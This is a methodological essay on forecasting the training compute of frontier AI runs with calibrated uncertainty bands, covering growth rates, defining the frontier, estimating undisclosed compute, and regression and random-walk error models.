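# Combining trend extrapolations to forecast frontier AI training compute with calibrated uncertainty bands

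## Training compute, trends and what a calibrated band promises

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Forecasters count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with decimals. A European Commission publication, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, uses the same unit and describes two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters. The count normally covers only the final training run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a large public database of such estimates, excludes the experiments that precede that run. By this count, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

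Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 million billion billion operations. It also estimates that the run used roughly 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $490 million, but warns of "significant uncertainty" because xAI's public statements are vague.

A frontier run is the largest known training run, measured by compute, at a given date. The compute used in frontier runs has grown fast for more than a decade. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, reports growth of 5x a year since 2020 for the leading language models. Most forecasts of future runs begin by extending a rate like this one.

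### Growth on a logarithmic scale

When a quantity grows fivefold a year, all but the last few points on an ordinary chart lie flat along the bottom. Forecasters therefore work with the base-10 logarithm of FLOP, which turns growth at a constant rate into a straight line. On that scale 10^26 FLOP becomes 26, Grok 4 sits at 26.7, and one unit is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The scale also makes errors easier to handle, because estimates of training compute are typically wrong by some factor, and a factor of two, for example, is the same distance (0.3) anywhere on the scale.

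If compute grows by a factor g each year, then:

orders of magnitude per year = log10(g)

doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) / log10(g)

For g = 5, the first formula gives growth of 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, and the second gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.301 / 0.699, or 5.2 months. A doubling time of d months means compute grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so doubling every six months is 4x a year. After T years, the base-10 logarithm of compute has risen by T × log10(g).

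Converting an average of logarithms back to FLOP does not give the average in FLOP. The average of 28 and 30 is 29, which corresponds to 10^29 FLOP, but the average of 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP is about 5×10^29, because the larger number makes up almost all of the sum. Medians and other percentiles do not have this problem. The 90th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 90th percentile.

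### Who uses these forecasts

Legal thresholds are the simplest case. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The same article requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when technical developments make that necessary. Grok 4's training compute was already fifty times the threshold. To keep the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest run, the Commission would have to raise it tenfold every 17 months if compute grew 5x a year, or every 30 months if it grew 2.5x a year.

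Regulators also have to plan for the number of models they will supervise. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They forecast, with 90% probability for each range, that there will be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. They project the total compute that developers will spend on training, assume that the largest model takes some share of it, and distribute the total over models according to their size relative to the largest. An error in the estimated size of the largest model therefore also affects the counts. Epoch AI extrapolated from its own data and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

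Other users want a probability. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters for the probability that a developer will publish a model trained on at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. A single trend line can only give a yes or no, but a probability distribution over future compute gives this probability as the share of the distribution above 10^27 FLOP.

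### The running example: July 2029

A concrete version of the problem is to forecast the training compute of the largest run known by July 2029, four years after Grok 4. The forecast starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 10^26.7 FLOP for Grok 4. Developers often keep their figures private, and a run whose compute nobody outside the company can estimate does not count as known.

Grok 4 may no longer hold the record for training compute. *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), cites New York Times figures, based on Epoch AI's estimates, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations to train. If the frontier had grown 5x a year from Grok 4, it would have passed 10^27 in December 2025. If no larger run came before GPT-6 Astra, the frontier was already somewhat behind the 5x line in 2026. But because the estimates are so rough, one model is weak evidence of a slowdown.

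### Quantiles, coverage, calibration and sharpness

A quantile of a forecast is the value below which a given share of its probability lies. Suppose a forecaster puts the 10% quantile for July 2029 at 28.0 in log10 FLOP, the median at 29.0 and the 90% quantile at 29.8. The range from 28.0 to 29.8, or 10^28 to about 6×10^29 FLOP, is then an 80% prediction interval, meant to contain the outcome with 80% probability. The forecaster gives the outcome a 10% chance of landing below this range and a 10% chance of landing above it.

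One outcome is very weak evidence of whether the stated 80% was accurate. Suppose the same forecaster has issued ten such intervals for different dates, and six outcomes fell inside. Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the intervals, is 60%. A forecaster is calibrated when coverage equals the stated probability, so this one looks overconfident. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, give the general condition that events to which the forecaster assigns probability p should happen with relative frequency p.

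Wider intervals would fix the overconfidence, but an interval from 26 to 33 would be useless to a regulator even if it always contained the outcome. The narrowness of a forecast distribution is called its sharpness. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. It also points out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on the outcomes too. A forecaster can therefore make a forecast sharp on the day it is issued, but can check calibration only later, by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

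A simulation in the same paper shows why the rule needs both parts. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a mean from a normal distribution, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution around that mean, both with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows the mean each time and issues the right distribution. A second forecaster ignores the mean and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has variance 2. The standard calibration check records the forecast quantile at which each outcome landed and tests whether these quantile levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters pass, although the second one's intervals are about 40% longer, so the only way to tell them apart is to compare interval widths.

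A more troubling forecaster in the simulation picks at random among three faulty forecasts: one too high, one too low and one too wide. The faults almost cancel over the 10,000 rounds, so the check shows nearly perfect calibration even though every forecast was wrong. Similarly, a method that forecast too little training compute during a boom and too much during a slowdown might show respectable coverage over the whole period, but it would still mislead its users in both phases.

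### Why an interval for the growth rate is too narrow

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. A naive forecast for July 2029 would extend both ends of that interval for four years from Grok 4. Compute would grow by a factor of 256 at 4x a year and 1,296 at 6x, giving a range of 1.3×10^29 to 6.5×10^29 FLOP, a factor of five from bottom to top.

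That range reflects only how precisely the past data determine the average slope, assuming a single straight line fits the whole period. It is not a 90% prediction interval for a particular run, because individual runs scatter around the line. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale, so that a frontier run typically lands within a factor of 1.8 of the trend. Then a 90% prediction interval would span 0.8 orders of magnitude (more than a factor of six) even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly. More data would shrink the confidence interval for the growth rate towards zero but would not reduce the scatter.

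A growth-rate interval of 4x to 6x a year corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.053 orders of magnitude a year, which grows to 0.21 over four years. If the scatter of 0.25 is independent of this growth-rate error, the combined standard deviation is √(0.21² + 0.25²), or 0.33. The 90% prediction interval then runs from roughly 10^28.95 to 10^30.04 FLOP. That is about 1.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of twelve, compared with a factor of five from growth-rate error alone.

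Even this leaves out the error in the starting value and, more seriously, the possibility that growth between 2025 and 2029 will differ from growth since 2020. The error in the starting value can be large. Where developers disclose too little and Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

### Three growth rates, sixteen-fold apart

There is good reason to expect slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. A forecaster who expects growth in frontier training compute to slow, but not to 2.5x, might choose 3.2x a year, or half an order of magnitude. The table extends each rate for four years from Grok 4.

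| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years | Largest run in July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 625-fold | 3.1×10^29 FLOP (10^29.5) |
| 3.2x | 0.51 | 7.2 months | 105-fold | 5.2×10^28 FLOP (10^28.7) |
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 39-fold | 2.0×10^28 FLOP (10^28.3) |

The highest projection is sixteen times the lowest. Both slower paths also end below the bottom of the earlier twelve-fold interval, so a forecaster who relied on that interval would give each of them less than a one-in-twenty chance. We do not think the evidence for continued growth at 5x is nearly strong enough to justify odds that low.

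Kumar and Manning met the same difficulty when they projected the total compute for AI work. The historical record implied growth of 6.3x a year, while another analyst's study of chip production and data-centre construction implied 3.4x. After four years, projections based on these two rates differ by a factor of about twelve. Kumar and Manning gave the lower rate three times the weight of the higher one, which produced an estimate of 4.1x, and acknowledged that the weighting was subjective.

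It would be better to learn the weights from experience, but there is little of it. The background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative question notes that OpenAI found in 2018 that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and that researchers in 2022 found a doubling time of about six months for 2012 to 2022. Over four years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 18,000 and the second by 256. Data for every month or every model help less than their number suggests, because four-year forecasts made a month apart cover nearly the same period.

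The period from 2010 to 2026 contains only four non-overlapping four-year periods. A forecaster with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would capture at least three of four independent outcomes 82% of the time. A forecaster whose intervals are labelled 80% but cover only half of outcomes would do so 31% of the time.

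## Choosing the quantity and estimating where it stands now

There are few independent historical periods to learn from, and the most recent is the worst documented. A forecaster first has to choose which series to extend, because reasonable definitions of the frontier give compute levels that differ by almost a factor of ten. The next step is to estimate the latest value of that series, which was hard in 2026 because developers disclosed almost nothing about how they trained their leading models.

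### Defining the frontier

The record for the largest single run moves in jumps, while an average over the top 5 or 10 runs moves more smoothly and sits lower. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 ranked first at 4.6×10^26 FLOP. The geometric mean (the average of the logarithms, converted back to FLOP) was 1.0×10^26 for the top five and 6.4×10^25 for the top ten. The top-ten figure is 0.86 orders of magnitude below the record. An average is also less sensitive to one bad estimate. A tenfold error in the estimate for the largest run changes the record by a factor of ten, but changes the top-five mean by a factor of only 1.6.

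Picking the largest of several uncertain estimates also biases the record upwards. Suppose five runs used the same compute, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. The highest of the five estimates would then be too high by 0.35 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 2.2.

The largest models are often not the most capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew 5x a year. A forecaster who defines the frontier by capability would therefore find much slower growth in compute.

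When compute grows 5x a year, each month's difference in how a run is dated shifts the estimated level by 0.06 orders of magnitude. Dating a run by the start of training instead of a release eight months later therefore shifts the level by almost half an order of magnitude. The choice of date also changes the estimated growth rate if training takes longer every year, and Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Suppose one record run trains for six months, the next trains for 8.4 months and uses five times the compute, and the developers release them a year apart, each on the day training ends. The two runs started only 9.6 months apart, so growth is 5x a year by release date and 7.5x a year by start date.

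A series of known training runs omits those that outsiders cannot see or whose compute they cannot estimate. When Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, searched for models above 10^23 FLOP, they found 81 with enough published detail for an estimate and another 86 that might have passed the threshold but had too little published detail to tell. They could not count models that developers had trained but never announced. Estimation error aside, the largest known run is therefore a lower bound on the largest run. It can also rise without any new training when somebody discloses an old figure, so forecasting it partly means forecasting disclosure.

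Training compute includes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which is everything after that. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and developers' software rewards good answers. According to Epoch AI's GPT-5 analysis, most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. At that ratio, leaving out post-training lowers the total by only 0.004 orders of magnitude, but when the two stages use equal amounts, it lowers the total by 0.30. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of a fixed pretraining budget to 100% in eight months.

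Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart built on a database of published models, defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. Epoch AI raises a question this definition doesn't settle, which is whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data.

Numerical precision can matter even more. Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, and an Nvidia H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. For Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The database behind the Our World in Data chart gives no extra weight to operations that may be more valuable. A developer that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training on Rubin chips could raise its recorded compute by up to 0.64 orders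 of magnitude without using more chips or time.

The running example forecasts the training compute of the largest single run known as of July 2029. A run enters the series on the day an estimate of its compute becomes public. The total includes pretraining and post-training, counts all operations equally regardless of precision, and excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. The example uses the largest run because the legal thresholds apply to individual models, although a top-5 average would be easier to forecast.

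### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

Where a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, the estimate is simple:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads during training. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation includes only the parameters used.

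For other models, outsiders know more about the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, would perform 3.1×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If an analyst overestimates the number of chips, the training time and the utilisation by 30% each, the compute estimate will be 2.2 times the true value.

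Sometimes the only clue to a model's training compute is a developer's remark about cost. Willison (2025) quotes a statement Anthropic sent to the business-school professor Ethan Mollick, which said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch AI used comments of this kind to arrive at a best guess of 3.4×10^25 FLOP, with an about ninefold range from 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26.

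When even such remarks are missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score and takes the median over all benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models and estimated it from the remaining models.

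| Hidden model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 1.5x too low |

The average error was 2.2x, with a 90% range of 1.1x to 5.0x. Errors for frontier models are probably larger, because every model in the test had enough published detail for a direct calculation and none was at the frontier of 2026. Training methods also improve, so a recent model reaches a given score with less compute than the curve implies. Epoch AI declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because this would probably have made the estimate too high.

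Epoch AI also does not estimate compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning and which use extra compute when they answer. Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of an Anthropic article, show how badly the method could fail for these models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Pretraining loss also has limits as a guide to compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have now both published loss curves, but each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes. Loss also does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing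 the frontier*.

Even for a model as well known as GPT-4.5, estimates of training compute differ by a factor of about three. Epoch AI's list uses benchmark scores to put it at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow takes it as known that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or about 2×10^26 FLOP. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect describing the project as "aiming for another 10x jump". That quote describes a goal rather than a measured result, but the person who ran the systems is a better source than a benchmark curve, so the higher figure looks more likely.

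Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data gives the widest error range, warning in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. This is an outer limit, so the typical error could still be much smaller. The larger problem is that half the models on the organisation's chart have no estimate, and most of those are frontier models.

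### The state of the record in late 2026

An Epoch AI summary that links to a file from July 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the record had grown 5x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5×10^27 FLOP by July 2026 and 4.9×10^27 by December. The best candidate for a new record is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 FLOP according to the New York Times figures that Parekh cites. That would be a factor of five below the 5x trend in December 2026, but less than a factor of two below a trend of 2.5x a year from Grok 4.

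New estimates may not settle the matter soon. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists a database of over 3,700 models, updated on 24 November 2026. But Ritchie finds that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a crude estimate of training compute, and that no developer on her timeline of leading models reported a figure directly. Disclosure was already getting worse in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before, and that training compute was among the most opaque subjects. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of that fall.

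The missing estimates are therefore one possible explanation for the flat record, because a run of several times 10^27 FLOP could have taken place without any outsider being able to estimate its compute. If so, a single disclosure could raise the known record to the old trend.

Another explanation is the move to reinforcement learning, and GPT-5 is the clearest case. Compute had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier GPT generation, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. New post-training methods let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million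 and keep post-training at $2 million.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because post-training a large model takes many experiments and a lot of carefully collected data. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that GPT-4.5's weakness in coding was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

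Reinforcement learning explains a pause in compute growth better than a lasting slowdown. Its compute counts towards the total, so once it uses about as much as pretraining, further scaling of either stage raises the record. Epoch AI made this argument in September 2025 and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra supports that prediction because it exceeds even the higher figure for GPT-4.5, but the record did not return to the 5x line.

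The remaining explanation is that the runs themselves have grown more slowly. A shortage of chips cannot be the whole reason, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. But final training runs use only part of that computing power, and Epoch AI reports that most of it went to experiments in 2024. Developers with growing supplies of chips could still put a larger share into one run, so a few years of slow growth would not rule out a sudden jump.

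The best new evidence comes from Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models. He said that "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that a number used considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the 10^26 figure includes post-training.

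McCandlish said "most", which allows for exceptions, but did not name any. Nesov thinks they could include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably Opus 5.5. Even so, he uses 3×10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5.0, which would put it below Grok 4. McCandlish's statement also does not cover unreleased models or those from earlier years, and it is weak evidence about other companies because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

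Even a careful outsider's estimate can be far off. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3×10^26 8-bit operations, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After the disclosure he lowered his guesses to about 450 billion and 60, which imply 7×10^25 operations, a quarter of the earlier figure. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the estimate. The 30% cut in model size roughly halves it again, because compute rises with the square of model size when the amount of data rises in proportion to it.

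The evidence suggests that the compute used in final training runs has grown more slowly since mid-2025, but the apparent slowdown could well be due to missing estimates. For 5x growth to have continued, either GPT-6 Astra used five times as much compute as estimated or there was a much larger run that hasn't been disclosed. Such a large underestimate is unlikely if outsiders tend to guess too high, as they did with Claude. An undisclosed run is more plausible, because Google and others have disclosed so little.

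### Carrying the uncertain start into the band

On a logarithmic scale, a constant-growth forecast adds the same amount each year, so any error in the starting value carries through unchanged to every later date. If the record in December 2026 is estimated at 10^27 FLOP, accurate to within a factor of 3, the true value lies between 3.3×10^26 and 3×10^27 FLOP. This error alone could make every later forecast up to 0.48 orders of magnitude too high or too low. The lower bound may be too low, since the record cannot be below Grok 4's training compute if the estimate for Grok 4 is right.

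If the forecaster is 90% sure that the starting estimate is within a factor of 3, and the error is normally distributed in log10 units, its standard deviation is 0.48 (the log of 3) divided by 1.645, or 0.29. The earlier four-year band combined growth-rate error and scatter into a standard deviation of 0.33. Adding an independent starting error of 0.29 raises it to √(0.33² + 0.29²), or 0.44, and the ratio between the ends of the 90% interval grows from 12 to 27. This counts some error twice if the scatter of 0.25 comes from estimated values, because that scatter already includes errors in individual estimates. In that case, the forecaster should add only error that isn't already in the scatter, such as a tendency to overestimate every recent model.

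The choice of starting date matters as much. Four years of 5x annual growth from Grok 4 gives 3.1×10^29 FLOP in July 2029. Starting from 10^27 FLOP in December 2026, the same growth rate gives 6.4×10^28 by that date, about a fifth as much, because the known record only roughly doubled in the 17 months between the two starting dates. A forecaster who starts from Grok 4 and ignores those months assumes that the missing growth happened but isn't publicly known, or that developers will make it up by 2029.

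Forecasts that start from the same value share any error in it. If the true record is a third of the assumed one, a forecast based on chip supply and another based on past growth both start at three times the true value, and averaging them does not reduce the error.

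## Turning one trend into a forecast with a band

Once a forecaster has a starting value, the next step is to estimate a growth rate from past models and work out how far the outcome could stray from it. The usual tool is a log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log10 C(t) = a + b × t + error

C(t) is the training compute of a model released at time t, measured in years. The constant a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope in orders of magnitude a year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. The error is a model's distance above or below the line. We fit a and b by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

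### How precisely the data determine the slope

If developers release models at a steady rate, doubling the window cuts the standard error of the slope by a factor of 2.8, because it doubles the number of models and spreads them over twice the time. In Sevilla and Roldán's 2024 study for Epoch AI, models released between 2010 and May 2024 gave growth of 4.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Models released after February 2022 gave a similar rate, 4.4x, but an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x.

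Those intervals come from a bootstrap, which draws n models at random with replacement from a dataset of n models, so some appear several times and others not at all. It fits a line to the new dataset, records the slope and repeats this, typically 1,000 times. The 90% interval is the range covered by the middle 90% of the recorded slopes.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, also allowed for errors in the compute estimates. Before each fit, they multiplied every estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, because two ways of estimating compute for the same models had differed by about that much. For 98 models from 2010 to 2022, they found a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. For the seven models that set a compute record between 2016 and 2022, the interval was 2.3 to 19.3 months.

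The result is probably too narrow even as an interval for the slope. The random factors are independent, so they do not account for a tendency to overestimate the compute of all recent models, which would tilt the whole line. Drawing models one at a time also assumes that their errors are unrelated. In practice, a few companies train most of the largest models on the same generation of chips, so several models can be above the line for the same reason. Ten such models provide less information than ten independent observations would.

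### One database, many growth rates

Sevilla and Roldán fitted lines to several subsets of Epoch AI's database. A model counts as notable if, for example, its paper has over 1,000 citations or it set a new best result on a well-known benchmark. A top 10 model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The last row of the table is Epoch AI's current estimate for the top five language models.

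| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Orders of magnitude in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 2.5 |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 2.9 |
| Top 10 after a break in 2018, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 2.5 |
| Top 10 after a break in 2018, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 2.1 |
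| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4x to 12.2x) | 3.9 |
| Top 10 language models after a break in 2020 | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | 2.8 |
| Top 5 language models, current estimate | since 2020 | 5x (4x to 6x) | 2.8 |

Excluding the 9.5x rate, the highest and lowest rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of 6.6 after four years. Several of the intervals do not overlap because each one leaves out uncertainty about the choice of models and dates. Sevilla and Roldán call the range of 3.1x to 7.3x a 90% interval in their text but an 80% interval in their summary table. A 90% interval implies a standard deviation of 0.11 orders of magnitude a year for the slope, while an 80% interval implies 0.15.

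The definition of the frontier accounts for a large part of the spread. In their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues picked out unusually large models by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. On the 2024 data, that older definition gives growth of 3.7x a year since 2010, against 5.3x for the top 10, a difference that compounds to a factor of four after four years. The cut-off within a ranking matters much less, with the estimated slope staying between 5.15x and 5.44x a year for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20. Those results include no cut-off narrower than the top 5, so they do not show how the compute used in the single largest run changes over time.

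A few outliers can also change the result. DeepMind's Go-playing models AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used so much compute in 2017 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, which lowers the estimated rate after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x. Sevilla and Roldán excluded them as atypical because most of the models' compute went into simulated games that generated training data. That was reasonable in 2024, but the case for excluding them is weaker now that reinforcement learning, which also spends much of its compute on a model's own attempts at tasks, is a large part of training language models.

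The choice of window can distort a growth rate, as it does with the 9.5x rate for language models. In 2017, language models were small compared with the largest systems in other fields, and they caught up around 2020. A line fitted to the whole period therefore mixes the growth of the frontier with a catch-up that can't happen again. After mid-2020, when language models were the frontier, the rate drops to 5.0x.

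### Straight line or kinked line

The 2018 and 2020 breaks in the table come from fitting kinked lines, which change slope at some date. A kinked line always fits the past at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust: the second slope and the date of the break. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for the extra numbers. For a line fitted by least squares it is, up to a constant,

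BIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of models and k the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. Sevilla and Roldán also used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, fits the line to nine of them, measures the squared error on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test.

They compared a straight line with a kinked line, a line that can also jump at the break, and a hyperbolic curve, along which the growth rate keeps rising until compute becomes infinite at a finite date. These are the results for the top 10 without the AlphaGo models:

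| Shape | BIC | Cross-validation error | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 222.4 | 0.53 | 5.3x |
| Kinked | 201.5 | 0.51 | 4.2x |
| Jump and new slope | 203.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x |
| Hyperbolic | 261.6 | 0.76 | rising |

By BIC, the kinked line beats the straight one by 21 points, and it did better in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had already found a similar kink among models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. His BIC difference was 32, and he counts 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

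The evidence for the kink is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Cross-validation error falls only from 0.53 to 0.51, a change far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. This form of BIC also assumes that the errors of different models are independent. If errors are correlated over time, a series can have several fast years followed by several slow ones without any change in its underlying growth rate, and a kinked line will fit it well.

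Neither test shows which line to extend. The kinked line and the line with a jump differ by less than two BIC points, which Lohn counts as insignificant, yet their projections differ by a factor of 1.8 after four years. The hyperbolic curve, which predicts infinite compute, fits the top 10 badly. But for all notable models, its BIC is only 2.7 points worse than the straight line's, and its cross-validation error is slightly lower. Cross-validation helps little because the held-out models normally come from throughout the period, so it mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps between known points.

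Lohn took the kink as an early sign that diminishing returns were reducing demand for larger models. But between GPT-4 in March 2023 (2×10^25 FLOP) and Grok 4 in July 2025, record training compute rose 25-fold, or 4.0x a year. That is close to the 4.2x a year that Sevilla and Roldán found after 2018, so the kink looks like a single drop in the growth rate, not the start of a continuing decline.

Sevilla and Roldán recommended 4x to 5x a year as a baseline, partly because extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates came close to the compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. That range seems a sensible summary of growth up to 2024, but a forecaster has to estimate separately how likely another break in the trend is before 2029.

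### From a slope interval to a prediction interval

Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x a year, or 2.4 to 3.1 orders of magnitude over four years, leaves out the scatter of individual runs. Textbook regression has a formula that includes it. The standard deviation of the prediction error is

s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

where s is the scatter around the line, d is the distance in years from the average date in the data to the target date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of all the data points from that average date. With 16 yearly values and a scatter of 0.25 orders of magnitude, the result is 0.28 for a forecast one year ahead and 0.30 for four years ahead. The 90% interval at four years is about ±0.53.

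Oddly, the regression makes a four-year forecast hardly less certain than a one-year forecast, because it treats every deviation from the line as temporary. If compute is a factor of five below the line today, the regression still forecasts that next year's value will be on the line. But deviations tend to last. A company that postpones a data centre this year will have fewer chips next year too, and a company that has built a huge cluster will still have it.

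### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a model in which deviations are permanent. Write y for the base-10 logarithm of compute. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

The shocks are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation K. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds h years of estimated drift. The estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel, so this average equals the last value in the window minus the first, divided by m.

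The forecast can go wrong in two ways. One is that the estimated drift is off. An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies the drift by h, so this part contributes h²K²/m to the variance. The other is that new shocks arrive in each of the h years, which contributes hK². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add:

error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

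New shocks contribute most of the forecast error at short horizons, and error in the estimated drift contributes more once h exceeds m. More data reduce only the drift error.

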